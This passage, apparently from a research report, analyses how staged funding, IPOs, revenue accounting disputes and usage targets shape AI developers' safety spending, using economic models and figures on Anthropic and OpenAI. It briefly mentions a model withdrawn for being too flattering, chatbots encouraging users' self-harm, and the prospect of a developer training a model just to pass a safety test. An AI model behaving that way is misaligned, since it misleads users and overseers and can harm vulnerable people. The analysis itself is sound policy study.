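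Fixed commitments of this kind can make a cash-rich company dependent on outside funding again. Suppose Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 10 percent lower. If it could have cut its $9.9 billion of computing and infrastructure costs in proportion, its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $1.3 billion. If those costs were fixed, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion. After several weak years, Anthropic would have to ask shareholders or lenders for money to make its fixed payments, and those funders could attach new conditions.

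This pressure applies mainly to growth over several years. If a delayed release cost Anthropic 10 percent of one quarter's revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or 1.3 percent of its cash. By comparison, Cape Fear Advisors' two revenue estimates differ by about $112 billion in a single year. Anthropic can therefore easily afford a short delay for safety testing, unless the delay causes customers to move permanently to a competitor. A lasting restriction on what a model may do could cost far more.

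Fixed commitments can also make safety work cheaper. If Anthropic must pay for processors that customers are not using, testing a model on them costs almost nothing extra. But the company saves this money only when it has spare capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it bought $5 billion of computing under more expensive short-term contracts.

By the available figures, OpenAI is in a weaker financial position than Anthropic. Augment Pulse, an investment newsletter, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had first-quarter 2026 revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around −122 percent, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's filings imply a loss of about $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion in the same quarter, a margin of −35 percent. The companies may define these figures differently, but the gap is large.

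The $110 billion that investors committed to OpenAI in February would, once fully paid, cover almost four years of losses at $7 billion a quarter. However, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the company's losses were widening by August. An operating loss also differs from the cash a company uses, because it leaves out the upfront cost of equipment and includes pay in shares. OpenAI could probably manage for some time if one investor refused it money, but it cannot yet pay for its plans from sales.

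### Suppliers who are also shareholders and customers

Weiss suggests looking for the person or company whose withdrawal would hurt a startup most. For Anthropic, this is more likely to be a supplier of computing power than an investor who provides only money. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and resell Claude, so either could put pressure on it by withholding an investment, delivering capacity late or promoting a rival model.

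The sums owed for computing are larger than the investments. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is at least 4.4 times what Amazon agreed to invest in April. Weiss notes that such investors may care more about early access to technology or higher cloud sales than about a return on their shares, and may steer a startup toward those goals.

These arrangements also limit how much Amazon and Google would gain from a rushed release. They collect their minimum payments even if Anthropic delays a product, and a serious accident could reduce the value of their shares. They gain from higher usage mainly when it exceeds the minimum or when they resell Claude.

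A supplier can have great leverage over an AI developer without owning any of its shares. Anthropic rents computing power under two agreements with SpaceX, which owns xAI, a competing AI developer. Cape Fear Advisors estimates the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore withdraw a large amount of capacity before Anthropic's long-term replacements are ready.

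However, SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. SpaceX earned 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If that is correct, ending the agreements would cost SpaceX about $5 billion a quarter until it found other customers.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported a week before the November listing was priced that companies in the AI chip supply chain also planned to invest about $26 billion in it. Anthropic may therefore gain many new shareholders but still rely on a few suppliers for much of its money.

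### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and expected trading to begin on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Parekh, but the final offering was 980 million shares. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of these and kept the proceeds. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion in total. SpaceX set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

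Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17 percent above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the closing price, Anthropic could have raised about $13 billion more from the same number of shares. Investors wanted to buy more shares than the company chose to sell.

OpenAI remains private. When it announced its confidential IPO filing in June, it had not decided when to list and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

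Shareholders who are disappointed by a quarter's results cannot take back the money a listed company raised by selling shares. By late July, SpaceX's shares were 15 percent below their offering price, but the company kept the proceeds of its listing. In this respect, public shareholders have less power than an investor who has not yet paid.

But a falling share price still matters, as does a lower price in a private round, and employees whose shares lose value may leave. Quarterly results also show the cost of a delayed release within three months.

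Public shareholders who want faster releases from Anthropic can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses the majority of the board.

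Research on other industries suggests that a stock market listing can nevertheless lead companies to favour short-term results. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested roughly 7 percent of their assets a year, compared with roughly 4 percent for the listed ones. They also increased investment more when opportunities improved. The differences were greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is consistent with stock market pressure causing them.

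Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so he used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to isolate the effect of going public. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but should not otherwise affect the quality of its later research. He found that going public reduced the quality of a company's own inventions by about 40 percent, measured by how often later patents cited them. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive, although the companies also hired new inventors and bought more inventions from outside.

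Neither paper measured safety work, but it resembles the investment and research they studied in some ways. It often costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all, and it depends on skilled researchers who could leave once they can sell their shares. Asker and colleagues' findings apply less directly to AI developers, because the private companies they studied mostly had a few owners and little outside pressure. A private AI developer that must meet revenue targets or raise money every few months may already face as much short-term pressure as a listed company. Bernstein's comparison applies more directly, because the companies that withdrew their filings had also been seeking outside capital.

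Preparing to go public can also put pressure on a developer. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up, according to Dina. OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep usage and revenue rising before it lists, even though Amazon has already paid its conditional $35 billion.

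## How staged payments reward inflated performance figures

A founder whose next payment depends on an interim result can either improve the result or make it look better than it is. In two economic models, the second option, called window dressing, is a predictable effect of the investor's right to stop paying. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disagreed since April 2026 about how to count revenue. Such accounting choices do not make an AI model less safe, but other ways to raise a usage figure change the product and can harm its users.

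### Why the right to stop paying invites window dressing

Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, argued that when an investor can abandon a project, a founder who wants it to continue has a reason to make its short-term results look better than they are, because this makes the investor less likely to shut it down.

Window dressing makes the option to abandon less valuable. In the earlier example, a project had a 70 percent chance of failing, and the investor could expect to gain 17 by paying the last 30 only after good news. Suppose founders can disguise one in five failing projects as successes. The investor then pays the last 30 for a failing project in 14 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.2), and the expected gain falls to 12.8. If founders could disguise every failure, staging would have no advantage over paying everything upfront.

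Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Window dressing then makes the investor more likely to convert and take a substantial part of the company. Suppose, for illustration, that window dressing cuts the chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points, and that avoiding a shutdown is worth 5 to the founder. The founder gains 0.5 on average. If it also raises the chance of conversion by 10 points, and conversion costs the founder 8, the founder loses 0.8 on average, which exceeds the gain, and does better by reporting honestly. In an earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they found that a founder financed by a plain mixture of debt and shares always manipulates the results.

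Wang and Wang (2007), in *Convertibles and Milestones in Staged Financing*, report that investors used convertible securities for 93 percent of venture investments in 2005. This figure fits Cornelli and Yosha's theory but does not confirm it, because investors have other reasons to use convertibles. In Wang and Wang's own model, convertibles also help investors deal with default and bankruptcy.

### How Laux's model works

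Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with a model in which the founder also chooses how hard to work. The main version is about investors replacing a founder. Laux then adapts it to staged financing, where events happen in this order:

1. The founder raises money, then chooses how hard to work and how much to manipulate the results. Investors cannot see either choice.
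2. The company reports a good or bad interim result. A good project always produces a good result, while a bad one does so only if the manipulation succeeds.
3. The investor pays for the next stage after a good result and ends the project after a bad one.
4. The project pays out, and the two sides divide the money as the contract requires.

The founder's best level of manipulation is

m = max{0, (1 − a)(B + Yl − Yr)/k}

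where

- m is the probability that a bad project produces a good result
- a is the probability that the project is good, which rises if the founder works hard
- B is the founder's private benefit from continuing, apart from any payment
- Yl is what the founder receives if the project continues and then does poorly
- Yr is the termination payment, which the founder receives if the investor ends the project
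- k measures how costly manipulation is.

The founder chooses m before knowing whether the project is good. Manipulation helps only if the project is bad, which has probability 1 − a, because the founder then gets B + Yl instead of the termination payment Yr. Manipulation costs ½km², so each increase in m costs more than the last, and the founder raises m until the extra cost equals the expected gain. If Yr is at least B + Yl, manipulation gains the founder nothing, so m is zero.

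Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 0.6, B = 2, Yl = 0 and k = 3. A termination payment of 0.5 gives m = 0.4 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.20. Out of 100 projects, 60 are good and 40 are bad, and 8 of the bad ones pass. The investor continues 68 projects, of which about 12 percent are bad.

| Termination payment | Bad projects that pass | All projects continued | Bad share of those continued |
|---|---|---|---|
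| 0 | 27% | 71% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The investors in this model cannot tell which 8 of the 68 projects are bad, but they know how much manipulation to expect and ask for better terms to make up for it. The founder therefore bears the cost of the manipulation, and would prefer a contract that removed the temptation.

A "bad" project in this model is one that earns little money, so a dangerous product that sells well would count as good. The model therefore explains why investors keep funding weak companies but does not by itself predict harm to the public.

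### Why founders short of capital cannot afford to remove the temptation

In the illustration, a termination payment of 2 would eliminate manipulation. But the investor would have to pay it in 40 percent of cases, after the project had failed. The payment would also make failure less painful for the founder, who would need a larger reward for success to keep working hard. Both costs reduce investors' expected return. A founder who needs little outside money can still offer them a high enough return, while one who needs a lot has to accept a smaller termination payment.

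Laux gives a numerical example for the version about replacing founders, again with B equal to 2. A founder who needs to raise 4.32 or less can have the full payment of 2 and does not manipulate. A founder who needs 4.78 can have only 1.39, and by the formula about 15 percent of unsuitable founders keep their jobs. Nobody will fund a founder who needs more than 5.01.

The founder and investor cannot fix this by renegotiating once the investor has paid. Raising the termination payment would increase their combined gains but leave the investor worse off, and a founder without money cannot compensate the investor.

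Laux's Proposition 6 is that, for founders short of capital, a larger follow-on investment leads to more manipulation. Investors expect to spend more in the next stage, including on bad projects that pass, so they can afford less for termination payments. The smaller payment then gives the founder more reason to manipulate. Applying Laux's equations to the figures in his example, with a first payment of 4.5, gives these results:

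| Follow-on investment | Largest affordable termination payment | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.42 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | 23% |

So the investor's information gets worse just as the decision becomes more expensive to get wrong.

Laux expects this problem to be severe in AI because investors struggle to evaluate the technology. A company's results on selected benchmarks may reveal little about whether it can make money. In the model, this opacity makes manipulation easier, which is represented by a lower k. If k falls from 3 to 1.5 in the first illustration, 40 percent of bad projects pass instead of 20 percent, even if the termination payment stays at 0.5.

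The model fits a small AI developer with one main investor better than it fits Anthropic. In Laux's model, the investor ends the whole venture by refusing to pay, but Anthropic has enough cash to continue without Google's conditional $30 billion. If the founder lost only 0.2 instead of 2 when a payment was withheld, and there were no termination payment, m would be under 3 percent. Proposition 6 therefore does not imply that the largest AI deals produce the most manipulation.

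Laux's paper is theoretical and does not measure manipulation, but it offers a new explanation for an older finding. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that venture investors abandoned more internet startups after cloud computing made these companies cheaper to start, beginning in 2006. They concluded that the lower cost had led investors to try riskier companies. Laux suggests that founders who needed less money also manipulated less, so investors could identify failures more easily. He proposes testing this by checking whether early results became better predictors of success at the affected companies.

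### Why the two models disagree about convertibles

Cornelli and Yosha found that a convertible can eliminate window dressing, while Laux found that it does not solve the problem. Their results differ because only Laux's model lets the founder choose how hard to work. A convertible discourages manipulation by letting the investor take more of the company after a good interim result. Hard work also makes good results more likely, so in Laux's model the convertible discourages work too. A termination payment avoids this problem by rewarding the founder after a bad result and leaving the reward for success intact.

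Laux's objection is weaker for founders who would work hard regardless of their share. However, Cornelli and Yosha's remedy deters window dressing only while better results could still make conversion more likely. Amazon's convertible notes in Anthropic became far more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that changes in the value of convertible notes caused most of the company's $80 billion accounting loss in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz described these notes as already converted in practice. If so, Anthropic's founders could not lose any more to conversion by reporting better results, so the notes no longer discouraged window dressing.

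### How AI developers count revenue

Founders can offer steep discounts to bring sales forward, run promotions that inflate user engagement, or define a measure in a flattering way. These examples are Laux's, and each can affect run-rate revenue.

Suppose a developer sells $100 million of AI services a month and offers customers 10 percent off if they buy $20 million of next month's usage now. This month's sales rise to $118 million, and the run-rate (monthly sales times 12) rises from $1.2 billion to about $1.42 billion, although the discount costs the developer $2 million and it will sell less next month. At 21 times run-rate, the ratio in Anthropic's May round, the increase would add about $4.5 billion to the company's valuation. An investor who asked for several months of sales figures would probably notice.

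Discounts are also an ordinary way to compete. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that both companies offer them to business customers. Anthropic was strict with customers who had used up what they bought, while OpenAI was more flexible. Neither company's approach shows that it was trying to inflate its figures for investors.

The main public dispute is about sales through cloud companies. In April 2026, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo that Anthropic's run-rate was "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Gizmodo reported OpenAI's estimate that Anthropic had overstated its $30 billion run-rate by about $8 billion. At $22 billion, Anthropic would have been behind OpenAI's figure of around $24 billion.

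*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) uses a $100 sale to explain the difference between gross and net accounting. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic can use gross accounting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales and records only its own share. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, under which the choice depends on factors such as who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

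The available figures do not support OpenAI's estimate that Anthropic's run-rate was overstated by $8 billion. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account of Reuters' reporting on Anthropic's draft prospectus, puts 2025 sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion and the fees on them at about $351 million, or 16 percent. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of sales in the first half of 2026. At those rates, a $30 billion run-rate would include $14.4 billion of cloud sales and about $2.3 billion of fees. Subtracting the fees would have reduced the run-rate to about $27.7 billion, still above OpenAI's. For the overstatement to reach $8 billion, the cloud companies would have had to keep 56 percent of these sales.

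News outlets reported in September that OpenAI's run-rate was nearing $70 billion, but by the company's usual method it was $50 billion. According to Mills, the higher figure came from an attempt to apply Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that investors who tried to convert the figures themselves concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately. Technology shares fell that week, partly because of the lower figure.

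This episode is mixed evidence on how much window dressing matters. Investors cared so much about revenue growth that a change of definition moved share prices. But they knew the two companies counted differently and asked for comparable figures, so a founder could not rely on a flattering definition going unnoticed.

Critics have also attacked the run-rate itself. Scherer (2026), in *Block the IPO*, an opinion piece urging regulators to stop Anthropic's listing, pointed out that a company can wait for an unusually good month before announcing its run-rate. He noted that Anthropic announced a $9 billion run-rate at the end of 2025, although its revenue over the previous three years totalled only about $5 billion. Fast growth also produces such a gap, so the gap alone does not show manipulation. If sales grew by 15 percent a month, a company with a $9 billion run-rate in December would have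 brought in about $4.7 billion of revenue that year, close to Anthropic's actual $4.6 billion.

Companies have less room for such choices in listing documents, but they still have some. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, First Read* that the company's October S-1 gave third-quarter revenue only as a ratio, 86 times the figure for the last quarter of 2024. The ratio emphasized long-term growth when growth was slowing. Revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and about $5.3 billion in the third. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding the results. Mowshowitz considered this unrealistic, because the company had only 26 days after the quarter ended to prepare full accounts. Anthropic published the quarter's results in its amended filing, more than two weeks before it priced its shares.

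Profit figures can differ even more than revenue figures. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was about 3 percent of revenue, but the company told investors it had an "adjusted" operating margin of 11 percent, which leaves out some costs, including pay in shares.

Developers have similar discretion over user counts. Someone who opens a chatbot once after receiving a free trial counts as a weekly user, as does someone who uses it for hours every day. A funding target based on weekly users would therefore reward a developer for attracting many occasional users.

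### When a higher figure means more harm

A developer can inflate a usage figure or cut safety work without doing the other. How much a method of inflating the figure endangers users depends on whether it changes the product or only the reported number.

| Way to raise the figure | What changes | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Count cloud sales in full | The accounts | None directly |
| Announce the run-rate after a strong month | The date of the announcement | None directly |
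| Discount early usage | The price and timing of sales | Usually small |
| Offer free trials | The number of users | Exposes more people to any existing fault |
| Add features that encourage longer use | The product | Can harm users directly |

Engagement features are the clearest case where raising the figure can itself cause harm. A chatbot that agrees with its users may keep them talking longer, but it can also encourage a false belief or a dangerous plan. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. But making a model more accurate improves both the service and the figure, because people also return for accurate answers.

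Discounts and promotions can affect safety indirectly, if serving the extra usage takes computing power and staff away from testing.

Window dressing can reduce the pressure on safety. Suppose a developer is about to miss a revenue target and could reach it by changing how it counts cloud sales or by releasing a model a month early. If the contract allows the accounting change, that is the easier choice, and the developer can keep the extra month of testing. An investor who defines revenue strictly gets a more reliable figure, but the developer can then reach the target only through discounts, promotions or faster releases. The effect of Google's revenue targets on Anthropic therefore depends partly on their contract's definition of revenue, which Anthropic has not published.

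Replacing the revenue target with a safety target would not remove the incentive to manipulate the result. A developer paid for passing a safety test has a reason to choose an easy test or train its model specifically to pass. Laux's argument applies to any interim result that releases funding and that the founder can influence.

### Why some investors object to fixed milestones

Founders can also do harm by honestly meeting the wrong target. The venture investor Fred Wilson argues this in AVC's *Milestone Based Investing*, where he agrees with the entrepreneur Chris Dixon that investors should not write milestones into early-stage deals. The company may discover that what seemed important at signing no longer matters. It then has to renegotiate, or the founder "ends up targeting the wrong things just to get the money".

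In a comment on the article, someone who had worked at the newspaper company Knight Ridder described a similar problem with managers' bonuses. The company set objectives in the autumn for the following year, but by the middle of that year the business's real objectives had always changed, so managers spent time gaming the old ones to get paid.

An AI developer might discover a dangerous fault in a model after agreeing to a sales target. Fixing the fault would become its most important task, but its next payment would still depend only on sales. The investor could agree to change the target, but one who wanted a larger share of the company might demand better terms in return.

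Wilson also objects to the fixed price. In his example, investors agree to pay $3 million in three equal tranches for 25 percent of a company, or about 8.3 percent for each $1 million. The second tranche depends on shipping a product and the third on signing the first revenue contract. If the company is worth $30 million by the time it ships the product, $1 million of new money should buy only about 3.2 percent, but the founder still gives up 8.3 percent. A founder who could easily raise money elsewhere might even prefer to miss the milestone. Like Cornelli and Yosha's convertible, the fixed price lets the investor take more of the company cheaply after a good result.

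Wilson recommends smaller and more frequent rounds, with a new price each time. This would free an AI developer from an outdated target and let investors account for newly discovered safety problems. But several readers objected that founders would have to spend much more of their time raising money. Frequent rounds would also give the developer more chances to raise its share price with a higher run-rate.

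## How a usage target changes spending on safety

A usage target gives an AI developer a reason to cut its safety budget if moving the staff, money or processors elsewhere would raise usage, and if the developer is close enough to the target that the extra usage could affect whether it meets it. If safer models attract customers, the target is instead a reason to spend more on safety. Businesses seem to value reliability, but they have little reason to pay for protection against rare disasters or harm to strangers. Developers publish so little about their safety budgets that outsiders cannot yet check whether a usage target has changed one.

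### Rewarding one task when two matter

Premises 3 and 4, that the measure does not register safety work and that safety work lowers measured usage, together describe a well-studied problem in the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do when it can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

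For a worker who does not mind risk, and an employer who cannot measure the second task at all, their formula for the best reward per unit of the measured task reduces to

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

where

- B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer
- C₁₂ is how much harder doing more of one task makes the other
- C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it.

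Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₂₂ is 2. If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best reward is 1. If they compete for the worker's time and C₁₂ is 1, the best reward falls to 0.5, because a higher reward would take too much effort away from the unmeasured task. If doing one task makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −1, the best reward rises to 1.5.

If we replace the employer with an investor, the measured task is raising usage and the unmeasured task is safety. An investor who would lose nothing from an unsafe model has a B₂ of zero and prefers the full reward of 1, even if the tasks compete. Google owns part of Anthropic and resells Claude, so it would lose money if an accident drove customers away. But it has much less reason to weaken a revenue target to prevent harm that never affects Anthropic's sales or legal costs.

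Holmstrom and Milgrom also found cases where the employer should not reward the measured task at all. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder works. If careless work would make the job worthless, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. The equivalent for an AI developer is unconditional funding.

That result holds only if the builder does some careful work without a bonus. Anthropic plausibly fits, since its legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly. xAI fits less well. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded nine developers, reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Removing a revenue target would not by itself make a company without a safety team start one.

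Some employers seem to weaken rewards where this problem is serious. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when they found individual sales hard to measure. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus based on sales or profit.

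Another remedy is to give the measured tasks to one worker and the unmeasured ones to another. An AI developer can do this by giving a safety team its own staff and processors, so that no engineer has to choose between testing a model and selling it. However, the executives who divide the budget between teams still have to meet the target.

### Why investors' scepticism does not remove the pressure

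Investors know that companies have reasons to improve their short-term figures. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that companies can keep doing this even when investors are not fooled.

Suppose investors assume that every developer inflates its run-rate revenue by 10 percent. A developer that honestly reports $10 billion is then valued as if it had about $9.1 billion, and it would have to report $11 billion to be valued on its true revenue. All developers would be better off if none inflated their figures, but a developer that stops while investors still expect inflated figures loses money.

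In Stein's model, managers raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings next year, for example by skipping a worthwhile investment. Investors cannot see how much they have done this. Managers continue until the last extra dollar this year costs the company

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

dollars next year. Here r is the return that investors require, π is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell soon, and a is the weight that investors give to current earnings when they forecast future ones.

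With r at 10 percent and π at zero, the cost is $1.10, and managers accept every project that returns more than 10 percent. If they expect to sell a tenth of their shares and a is 0.2, the cost rises to about $1.47, and they reject any project that returns less than about 47 percent.

π is higher when a company has little cash and must issue new shares. By this measure, Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, is under less pressure than OpenAI. But employees and early investors who plan to sell shares can increase the pressure at either company.

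Managers in the model cut spending that investors cannot see. A new factory is easy to identify in the accounts, while extra customer service staff may just look like higher running costs. Much safety work is similarly hard to see. Investors can count a developer's data centres but may not know whether it spent four weeks or eight testing an AI system. Safety testing is therefore more vulnerable to such cuts than construction is.

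Stein's model is about earnings, not revenue. If a developer cuts $50 million from safety research, its profit immediately rises by $50 million, but its revenue does not change. The cut helps the developer reach a revenue target only if it uses the money to increase sales.

Stein expected start-ups to face less of this pressure because their current earnings reveal little about products they have yet to develop. But investors in AI developers pay close attention to revenue growth instead of earnings, so these companies may face the pressure even as start-ups.

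*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a company that must divide its effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins. When investors focus on growth, managers who care about the share price keep pursuing it after it stops being the best strategy. Later they put too much effort into cutting costs. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described such a sequence in his 2001 letter to shareholders. He wrote that the company had devoted four years to growth and then almost two nearly exclusively to lowering costs.

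That model does not include safety, but either phase could reduce spending on it. During the growth phase, product teams compete with safety teams for staff and processors. During the cost-cutting phase, a company can cut safety research without immediately losing sales. If AI investors shifted their attention from growth to profit, safety spending might therefore remain under as much pressure, but for a different reason.

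The economist Michael Jensen, whose views Stein was disputing, argued that investor pressure is useful because it stops managers from spending money on their own preferences. Some safety spending may be wasteful, such as a test that duplicates another. Under both theories, pressure lowers spending, so a smaller budget does not show which is right.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI did not test how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it specifically for a harmful task. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested versions trained only to be helpful, and that this was appropriate for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it does not release. Skipping the test may have been sound judgement, a way to save money, or both.

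### A threshold model

A funding target's effect on a safety budget depends heavily on how close the developer is to the target. A simple model with invented numbers shows why.

An investor pays a tranche F if usage passes a target. The developer has a fixed budget, and each unit it moves from growth to safety lowers expected usage by one unit. Actual usage differs from expected usage by a random amount, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Let z be the distance between expected usage and the target, measured in standard deviations. Moving one more unit to safety then reduces the expected payment by

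F × φ(z)/σ

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, about 0.40 at the centre and 0.05 two standard deviations away.

The table sets F at $30 billion, the size of Google's conditional commitment to Anthropic, and σ at 10. The other figures are not estimates for any company.

| Distance from target | Chance of payment if below | Chance of payment if above | Expected funding lost per unit of safety |
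|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 50% | $1.20 billion |
| 10 units | 16% | 84% | $0.73 billion |
| 20 units | 2% | 98% | $0.16 billion |
| 30 units | 0.1% | 99.9% | $0.01 billion |

The pressure on safety spending is greatest when a developer's usage is close to the target. It almost disappears when usage is well above the target, because the developer will get the money anyway, or far below it, because the developer will almost certainly miss the target whatever it does.

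Suppose each unit spent on growth brings in $1 billion of ordinary profit. Safety spending initially saves the developer $3 billion per unit by preventing accidents, and this saving falls by $0.1 billion with each unit spent. Without the tranche, the developer would spend 20 units on safety, the point at which another unit is worth $1 billion to it in either use.

If a tranche of funding is paid only when usage reaches a target, a developer that expects to miss the target by 12 units would cut its safety budget from 20 units to 8. The cut would raise its expected usage exactly to the target and its chance of payment from 12 to 50 percent. A developer that expects to beat the target by 20 units would cut only about one unit, and one that expects to miss by 30 units would hardly change its budget.

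As the deadline approaches, the developer can predict its final usage more accurately, so σ falls and the pressure becomes more concentrated near the target. If σ falls to 5, the cost per unit doubles to about $2.4 billion at the target but falls to less than $1 million at 20 units from it.

In the model, losing the tranche costs the developer $30 billion. That is too high for a developer with other willing investors, because it could sell them the shares that the original investor would have received. If replacing the money would cost an extra 10 percent, missing the target costs $3 billion, and the highest figure in the table falls from $1.20 billion to $0.12 billion. A small developer that would have to close without the tranche could lose more than $30 billion.

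It may also overstate how much growth a developer gives up for safety. A safety researcher may not be much use in sales, and idle processors can run safety tests without taking capacity from customers. If only half of each unit spent on safety would otherwise have helped growth, the costs in the table halve.

When funding depends on the share price in the next round, the pressure to increase revenue doesn't peak at a particular threshold, because extra annualized revenue can raise that price whether the company is ahead of its plan or behind.

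### When safety wins customers

Premise 4 fails for safety work that brings in more usage than the same money would if spent on growth. Suppose one unit of spending attracts 1.5 units of usage when spent on safety and one unit when spent on growth. Moving one unit of spending from growth to safety then raises expected usage by 0.5 units. At the threshold, this increases the expected payment by about $0.6 billion, so the target gives the developer a reason to spend more on safety.

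A developer may do both kinds of safety work. Suppose a project to prevent errors attracts 1.5 units of usage and a project to prevent biological attacks attracts none. The same target then rewards the first by $0.6 billion per unit and penalises the second by $1.2 billion per unit. The total safety budget could grow while spending on the most severe risks shrinks.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Whether customers will pay to avoid a harm depends less on its category than on who suffers it and how often.

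| Harm | Who mainly suffers | Would preventing it attract customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, faulty code | The customer | Usually |
| A chatbot encouraging self-harm | The user and their family | Sometimes, especially after publicity |
| Scams, fraud, fake intimate images | Third parties | Rarely |
| Help with a biological weapon | The public | Rarely |
| Loss of human control over AI | Potentially everyone | Rarely, before it happens |

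Even a business that would suffer in a catastrophe has little reason to pay to prevent one. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost the business $10 million. Removing that risk is worth only about $1,000 a year to the business, and it would get the same protection if other customers paid instead. Buying from a careful developer also would not protect it from an accident caused by a less careful competitor.

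Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But a developer may not earn more by reducing such risks just because its investors know about them.

The Future of Life Institute's grades fit this split between harms. Seven of the nine developers got a lower grade for existential safety (preparation for the most extreme risks) than for current harms. Anthropic, for example, got a D+ and a B−, respectively. The other two developers, xAI and Mistral, got an F for both. The gap may have causes other than customer demand, since nobody has a proven method for controlling AI much more capable than today's, and the reviewers graded against an absolute standard. The current-harms grade also covers matters that most customers do not experience, such as military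 use.

Developers can also spend on preventing harm to users for reasons other than keeping customers. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. OpenAI has since added tests of how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long conversations, and now runs them before each launch. The lawsuits and the publicity around them may have influenced this decision more than any loss of customers.

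### Tsoy's model of a provider and its client firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how far customer demand can lead an AI provider to invest in safety. It models one provider and at least two competing businesses that use its AI. In the paper's example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose reputation or pay fines when such accidents happen, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

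Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each client firm negotiates its fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A safer model saves client firms money, so they will pay more for it. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even though it bears no accident costs. The same investment helps every client, so the return grows with the number of clients.

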